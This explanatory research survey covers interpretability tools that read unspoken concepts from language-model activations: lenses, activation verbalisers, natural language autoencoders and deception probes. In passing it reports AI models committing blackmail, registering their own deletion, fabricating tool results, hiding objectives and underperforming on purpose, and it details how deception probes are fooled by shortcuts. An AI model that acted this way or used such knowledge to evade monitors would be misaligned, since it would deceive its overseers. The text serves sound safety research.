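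On the transcript of a model committing blackmail, the J-lens returned the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens returned "blackmail". Swapping templates can also change a model's output. In one test, a prompt identified Tchaikovsky only by two of his ballets, and the model correctly gave the composer's nationality as "Russian". Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the two names did not change the answer to "German".

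Gurnee and colleagues then tested both lenses on longer words, using 126 multi-step prompts whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The same pattern appeared when they swapped concepts in 112 pairs, 59 of which involved multi-token concepts. On single-token concepts, the two lenses were roughly equal, with each doing slightly better on some sets of prompts and tests.

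The template lens also has faults that the J-lens lacks. In early layers it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, probably because both are fitted to predict what the model will say. In the last layer, where a lens should show the next word almost perfectly, that word was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they were irrelevant, and the researchers deleted them from the list.

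Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so the full list takes millions. The more basic limitation is that someone has to choose the words first. A template for "blackmail" is easy to build, but nobody can list every phrase that might describe a plan.

### The oracle lens

The oracle lens, from the same appendix, removes the need for a list. It uses two auxiliary models. The reconstructor learns from template vectors to convert any short phrase into a direction. The oracle reads an activation and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when the directions for its phrases, added together with nonnegative weights, come close to the original activation:

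activation ≈ c₁r(phrase₁) + c₂r(phrase₂) + … + c_K r(phrase_K), with every c ≥ 0

Here r is the reconstructor, which stays frozen while the oracle trains. In the main examples, the oracle proposed ten phrases of four tokens each for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, they explained 31% of the variance of the whitened activations at positions in the assistant's turns. This figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's much smaller share, because Gurnee and colleagues measured that share without whitening.

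The phrases can show how concepts are connected. In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him" at a harmless-looking word in an email's sign-off. Just before the return statement of a faulty function, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

At most positions, the phrases looked like predictions of upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and other boundaries, they sometimes read like comments on the situation. For example, at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers sampled continuations from the model at that position, they got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's training doesn't treat boundaries differently, so Gurnee and colleagues think the activations themselves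 differ there. If so, boundaries are a good place to look for concepts about the model's situation.

They also suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer false phrases than methods whose reconstructor keeps training, because a frozen reconstructor can't adapt to false phrases. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often the lens's phrases are wrong.

### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which has the model itself complete the fragments found by an ordinary token lens. It needs neither a fixed list nor auxiliary models. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to answer "event horizon" when given a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The first stage of Concept Lens puts the original sentence and the token "black" into a prompt about what the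 model is thinking of, and takes the model's likely completions, such as "black hole", as candidates.

The second stage scores each candidate against the activation. Adding up the vectors for the parts would be a poor way to represent a phrase, since "black hole" and "hole black" would then be identical. Instead, the model reads a fixed text that tells it to keep the candidate C in mind and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers take the activations from this unrelated sentence and pool them:

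v_C = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

In this formula, h_t(C) is the activation at position t, μ_t is the usual activation at that position, and the weights α_t come from a calibration on single-token words. If necessary, the method translates v_C to the layer being read by finding a vector there with the same effect through the J-lens. It then compares the effect of v_C with that of the original activation, and ranks candidates and ordinary tokens in one list.

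Gong and colleagues tested the vectors on 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", built v_C from the pieces, and checked which of the 500 whole-word J-lens directions was closest to it. The match was correct in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for simpler combinations of the pieces. This shows that the vector captures the whole word, but the test doesn't measure how often the full method finds an unknown concept, because the researchers supplied the word.

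The full method performs much worse. On 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, it placed the concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from another token lens, the R-lens. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time. Adding the right answer to the candidates raised the success rate to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the lens, so most failures occur because the method never proposes the right phrase. This is a serious weakness for concepts such as goals, whose names may not begin with any token near the top of the list.

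In another experiment, Concept Lens revealed something missing from the model's output. The model answered that Noor is the youngest for both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but the readout contained "youngest person" for the first and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. However, only the score ties the latter phrase to the original activation, because the first stage rereads the prompt and could detect the contradiction from that alone.

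### From patching to activation oracles

Methods that write sentences use a second language model, the verbaliser, in place of the vocabulary. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no further training when the verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers using these methods insert an activation from the model under study into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser's continuation is the readout. It can run to several words, but it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

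Later methods train the verbaliser. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes it on pairs of questions and answers about activations. The researchers know the answers because they wrote the instructions that produced the activations. For example, if an instruction told an assistant to talk about quantum paradoxes, the verbaliser learns to report this from activations later in the conversation. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are also trained on classification tasks and on predicting the text around an activation. Activation oracles suit concepts with no token because users can ask questions such as whether the model thinks it is being tested.

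A direct question can also suggest its own answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested several simply trained activation oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percentage points. Given an activation from a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers think such errors are harder to recognise than errors in an unprompted description, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

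### Where the verbaliser gets its answer

A verbaliser's correct answer may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. Even if it comes from the activation, it may only repeat the text the target model read, which researchers already have. Li and colleagues call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested whether Patchscopes and LIT provide such information.

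Their first experiment used benchmarks from earlier papers, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared each method with the same language model given only the text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Good scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the target model.

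To separate what the two models knew, they fine-tuned the target on biographies of made-up people. When the people's attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. With entirely invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. They then taught the invented facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. A faithful verbaliser should have failed this test, but the methods gave the invented answer in 12 to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute.

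These results are worrying, but the experiments had limitations. The invented data for the later tests had at most ten possible values per attribute, so some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. When both models had learned the facts, a linear probe on the target's activations reached only 18 to 38% accuracy, roughly the same as LIT, so the activations may not have contained much of the information. The experiments also used models with about eight billion parameters and verbalisers trained on a narrow set of questions. Still, they show that a proper test needs questions that can't be answered from the text or from what the verbaliser has already learned.

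### Natural language autoencoders

All the trained verbalisers so far learn from questions whose answers researchers already have. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns from activations alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and the independent researcher Slava Chalnev arrived at a closely related one around the same time. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from z. Training reduces the average squared error

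loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖², with z sampled from verbaliser(h)

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its last activation into a guess at the original activation.

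Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start, because the verbaliser has never received an activation from the middle of the network as input and would otherwise produce nonsense. Claude reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

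Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and each earns a reward equal to minus its reconstruction error. Training makes the better descriptions more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time from the same descriptions, and a penalty stops the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from its starting style. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

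FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation h̄, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative. When another language model used them to answer questions with checkable answers, its accuracy rose as training progressed for all three models. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86% on a classification task with Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tasks, which is the same weakness Li and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks. The tests are still useful for comparing stages of training.

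The stronger evidence comes from cases where a description led to a discovery. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt, as though the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. NLAs have also pointed to evaluation awareness that a model didn't express, and have helped automated auditors investigate a model with a hidden objective.

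NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The NLA then generates a description of about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description would cover many positions. Whether this works depends on how the model stores the concept. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word mostly appeared in descriptions of the activation at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it. In transcripts where a model had made up a result, descriptions pointed to the invention about equally often throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the averaged span became longer than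 the passage.

An NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B was better at reporting six of the secret words when it received an activation from an earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a version that reads 28 layers at once. It was better than the standard NLA at reporting these words, and about as good or better on the other tests.

### Why a good reconstruction does not prove a true description

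An NLA's reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Suppose the verbaliser names a particular Korean king whenever it reads an activation from a text about Korean history, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn that this name means "Korean history", which lowers the reconstruction error even when the claim about the king is false. Other false claims may not affect the reconstruction, in which case training does not penalise them.

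*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that true information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together, so a reconstructor that must give one answer of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description. The standard reward therefore can't distinguish this informative description from an empty one.

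*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that picking out a state is different from describing it. A nickname can tell everyone which person is meant without being true of that person. Similarly, a sentence can lead the reconstructor to the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does. On this view, a description is faithful only if it correctly states the activation's role in producing the output, and showing that requires intervening on the model.

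In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report the clearest experiment on this question. They trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. The first learned from Claude's honest guesses, and the second from guesses Claude had been told to make false. At the end of training, the first had a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Under lenient grading, 7.6% of the first NLA's claims about the text were true, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Two NLAs can therefore have almost the same reconstruction score but differ tenfold in accuracy.

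This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last few words of the text correctly even when told to lie, and these words matter most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start example, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at deleting irrelevant text, but much worse at correcting false text that the reconstructor can use.

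### How much of a description is false

Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's own NLA on Opus 4.6 is accurate for 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Its false claims tend to be close to the truth. For example, it wrongly stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular collection of royal annals.

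Smaller open models do worse. Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a reader who saw only the description could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Both results are possible because a description can be right about the topic and the next words even when everything else in it is made up.

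These percentages are hard to interpret when the aim is to find unspoken concepts, because this way of scoring could count a correct claim as unsupported. For example, a description might correctly report that the model suspects a test when the text doesn't mention tests. The percentages measure how often NLAs are wrong about things that can be checked, so they don't apply directly to claims about what the model is thinking, although they are a good reason to distrust those claims too.

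The evidence conflicts on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw the share of true claims fall from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. The open-model results agree with each other and come from separate teams, so the flat rate probably doesn't hold for the method in general. Larger models may behave differently, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude.

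In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false one and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most instances of a topic known to be present. The reconstruction stayed good when Dingeto paraphrased the text but became very poor when the content words were masked, which suggests that it relies on the general subject and very little on particular facts.

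Dingeto also built small artificial settings in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on words that were false. A separately trained reconstructor, given the same descriptions, still depended on the true claims but largely stopped depending on the coded words. Swapping in a second reconstructor is therefore a useful test for such codes.

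Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for hidden codes differently, by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, and they concluded that there was little evidence of hidden messages. But a paraphrase keeps a sentence's factual content, including a false name, so their test can rule out codes that depend on wording or word order, but not the kind Dingeto found. Nobody has yet shown that full-size NLAs use private codes of this kind.

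### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues change the reward. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" equally likely, and the word "horizontal" would then indicate "right". This rewards descriptions for including information that the standard method ignores. Compared with the standard method, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions remained about as useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

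Bazzani and Mossing add a judge to NLA training. It compares descriptions with the text and with likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using it only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. The judge ignores claims about the model's inner state because it can't check them, so any improvement in those claims would be a side effect.

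Dingeto's solution is to train the target model itself so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations. This removed the private codes in the artificial settings. On a small pretrained language model, new verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, but a probe could read it reliably and detect false statements about it. Researchers must decide in advance what should be readable, so the method doesn't help with a concept that nobody suspected.

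### Evidence that NLAs read something real

NLAs can be useful even though they confabulate. Bazzani and Mossing offer some of the best evidence that they can reveal information a model has but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language from an essay, the age group of a blog's author, and the period in which a book was written. Then they gave it the NLA's descriptions of its activations instead of the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, so it evidently represented something about the writer that it couldn't report when asked. A stronger model could infer the information from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone.

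They also set Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared in only about 1% of the descriptions of honest transcripts. The concept here is roughly "this is made up", which the model's output never expressed.

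NLAs have done less well on questions about causes. In one test, a hint marked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the task was to tell from a description whether the hint had caused the model's mistake. Scores rose early in training and then levelled off, and none of the redesigned NLAs did meaningfully better. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which using NLAs or several other methods was no better than using the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

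More training can remove useful information. Bazzani and Mossing found that every score improved in the first 100 steps, but reports of a book's period and of the method used to solve a maths problem then got worse while the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such information contributes little to rebuilding the activation, so other content gradually replaces it. Researchers choosing between versions of an NLA therefore shouldn't rely on FVE alone.

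### How its inventors say to use an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. They state that the training objective does not force descriptions to be faithful, and that the verbaliser could infer things the activation does not contain. They advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, because recurring claims about the text were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

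They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than the answer to a leading question. If nobody mentioned Russian and the NLA's descriptions keep mentioning it, the NLA can't be guessing from a question. The argument is reasonable, but the verbaliser can still pick up a theme from the text through the activation. Repeated descriptions can also share the same mistake, because neighbouring activations have most of their context in common. In practice, the researchers treat a description as a hypothesis and check it with other methods, in this case by finding the faulty training data.

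They also raise the possibility that some information in an activation is in a form that a model can't put into language at all, which matters especially for concepts without a word. For instance, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They don't know how common this is. Even a better verbaliser might then return a fluent description that omits the most important part.

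## Training a probe for a suspected concept

A probe tests for a concept the researcher has already described, whereas lenses and verbalisers have to produce the words for an activation. A researcher who suspects that a model represents "this document is forged" can collect texts where the concept should be present and texts where it should be absent, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This works even if the concept has no token. However, the classifier can use any difference between the two sets, including differences the researcher never noticed.

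Researchers have built probes for evaluation awareness and for plans in game-playing networks. Deception is the most useful case for judging the method, because several teams have recently tried similar probes on the same public datasets.

### From examples to a direction

Training a probe starts with contrasting examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to create them for deception. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supply the same reply in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Only the instruction differs, so the difference between the activations should reflect the intent to deceive. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

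The researchers record the activations at one layer and usually average them over the reply, which turns each example into one vector h with a label. The simplest probe is the difference between the two group averages:

d = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

score(h) = h · d / ‖d‖

The main alternative is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate and an offset b:

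P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training finds the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean difference includes every coordinate in which the groups differ on average. Logistic regression can give more weight to the coordinates that separate the groups most reliably, so it tends to fit the training examples better. But an activation has thousands of coordinates, and with fewer examples than coordinates, many directions fit the training data equally well. The direction that training finds may depend on chance patterns in that dataset.

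Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one whose probe does best on examples withheld from training. They normally report the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples the wrong way round.

It's not clear how much the layer matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. But they tried only three layers. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a similar probe on Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on cases where the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at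 layer 40. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that nearly all of its probes scored far below chance on these denials, and that the better depth depends on the kind of lie, so a layer that works for one kind is a poor default for another.

### A probe that learned the format

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for "the model suspects this document is forged". The forged documents in the training set all contain bullet points because one person wrote them from a template, while the genuine ones are plain paragraphs. Suppose only two coordinates of the activation matter. The first is 4 for text with bullet points and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model suspects a forgery and 0 otherwise.

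The forged documents give (4, 1) and the genuine ones (0, 0), so the mean difference is (4, 1). If we skip dividing by its length, forged documents score 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 and genuine ones score 0. With a cutoff at the midpoint, 8.5, the probe classifies every document correctly, including new ones from the same two sources.

When the formats are reversed, a forged document in plain paragraphs gives the activation (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe classifies it as genuine. A genuine document with bullet points gives (4, 0) and scores 16, so the probe classifies it as forged. The probe is now wrong every time, even though the activations still encode the model's suspicion.

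Including both formats in both groups fixes this. The averages are then (2, 1) and (2, 0), their difference is (0, 1), and the format cancels out. This only works for differences that the researcher has thought of.

### What each safeguard rules out

A powerful enough classifier can learn almost any labelling of its training data, so high accuracy may reflect the classifier's capacity and not what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Alongside the real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

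selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy was therefore weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason most probes are linear, although a linear probe can evidently memorise a lot too.

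High selectivity is weaker evidence that activations encode a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The forgery probe could have high selectivity even if it detects bullet points, because random labels are unrelated to both bullet points and forgery. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random word labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective. The paper questions whether a score on random labels comes only from the probe. An activation usually records which word it came from, and this helps a probe find the word's label.

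The control needs to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early positions in the reasoning worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

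Testing the probe on a different format guards against shortcuts like the bullet points. The new data should differ in source, layout and task, because a random tenth of the training set has the same incidental patterns as the rest. Even then, the two groups in the new data may differ in their wording. In the dataset of false denials of knowledge, for example, nearly every lie is some version of "I do not know", while most of the honest answers say that the model does know. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations.

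One of their probes detected denials of knowledge rather than lies. They built it by taking the model's average activation when it played characters who deny knowledge they have, and subtracting the average for honest characters. The probe flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but 0% of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.712, but 1,000 random directions gave a range that reached 0.733. On the full dataset that range reached 0.926, so even an AUROC above 0.9 can be very weak evidence. Comparing a probe with random directions takes very little work and is worth doing routinely.

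They had more success with a probe for whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one recorded, and supplied the same denials after both. The difference between the averages scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the range for random directions. The result also held on Mistral (0.840, with random directions reaching 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Some of the probe's success may come from the topic of the questions, because a classifier given only the text could separate the answerable from the unanswerable training questions 95% of the time.

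### Separating a property from its name

Probes can also show whether a token in a lens readout reflects the property itself or only its name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with 24 stimuli for each of four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation.

In the programming language category, the model processed a JavaScript function twice, first with a neutral instruction and then with an instruction to imagine that the function was written in Python. For comparison, it also processed a matching piece of real Python. In the other three categories, the instructions were to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals.

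Gurnee and colleagues measured two kinds of activation at the tokens of the text, across the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful readouts. The first was the J-lens activation of tokens that name the property, such as "python" or "past". The second was the activation of a mean-difference probe built from real examples with and without the property. They removed the probe's J-space part, which is the part that a combination of 25 J-lens directions could best reproduce. Otherwise the probe's activation might have risen just because the probe overlapped with the J-lens direction for a token such as "python".

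The instruction to imagine typically raised the name in the J-lens several standard deviations above baseline, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation in every category. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, even in some categories where the name hardly appeared in the J-lens, including the past-tense case described earlier.

So the name can be present without the property, and vice versa. Someone who sees "python" in a readout can't conclude that the model is treating the text as Python. If the same is true of goals, "deceive" might appear when the model is only thinking about deception, and it might not appear when the model is deceiving someone.

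That extension is uncertain, because all four properties are visible in the text. The JavaScript stayed the same when the model imagined Python, whereas the real Python contained different words and symbols. A probe that had learned to detect Python's typical symbols would have given the same result. The finding that the instruction changed the name but not the encoding of the text still holds. But a goal or a suspicion may have no visible signs in the text, and the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction could change its name with as little effect on its underlying representation.

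### The same passage with two questions

In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the model's behaviour, instead of a probe, as evidence that it was sensitive to a property of a text. They gave the model one of two questions, followed by the same short passage. One asked for the next word, which the model could get right only if it was sensitive to the property. The other asked it to name the property. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the J-lens's top ten tokens.

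In one passage the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked which part of speech was coming, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. Likewise, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more passages, on British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone, showed the same pattern. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but "British" and related tokens were mostly missing from the readout until the model was asked for the dialect.

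The passage is identical in both cases, so the question must cause the difference. Six worked examples can't show how common this is, but they fit the earlier line-length case, in which the model also used a property without its name appearing in the readout. They also suggest that auditors could ask the model about a suspected property and check whether its name appears. As with a probe, the auditor needs to know what to look for. Asking also changes what the model is doing, so a name that appears after the question doesn't show that it was there before.

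### How well deception probes generalise

Natarajan and colleagues report that a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, scored above 0.96 on datasets about concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on tests. When they used the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.689. It ranged from 0.374, on a dataset that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows, to 0.984, on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie. The best single instruction pair raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. They conclude that deception takes several different forms and that developers should build a probe for the kind that worries them most.

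Other teams found similar drops. Al Zami and colleagues' ordinary logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

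Yoo and Skapars also looked into why the probe failed. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-playing data varied most. Probes trained on the new datasets within these directions scored at least 0.869, so the information was available and the original probe had picked the wrong direction. When they used labels from the new data to select 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, a probe still trained only on role-playing data did almost as well. They then had a language model select directions by reading descriptions of the examples that activated each one, which required no labels from the new data. This raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

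von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the shortcuts. They had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the false answers always came after a character prompt, so a probe could simply detect the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. If the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the two options were "(13)" and "[11]".

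These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
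| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The last is von Klinski and colleagues' own, and its training data includes questions where following the instructions means giving the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the last column is expected, since they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The 0.976 is more impressive because the characters were not in the training data. There are probably other shortcuts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for specific shortcuts, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

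They also had to decide what counts as a lie. When a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it says as an assistant but agrees with its character. They label this a lie. Someone who wants to detect only intent to mislead the user might not, and would need a different probe. When a concept has no agreed name, the training labels define it, so they deserve as much scrutiny as the probe's accuracy.

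A probe with a high AUROC may also be useless in practice if honest behaviour is much more common than deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%. Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on false denials but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's standard threshold. A threshold set on ordinary conversations may be wrong for a new kind of text. The AUROC doesn't reveal this because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

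### What a probe does not show

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and the *AgentDecept* probe is an extreme case. Gemini wrote the transcripts, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe may be good at flagging suspicious transcripts, but it can't be reading Gemini's intentions.

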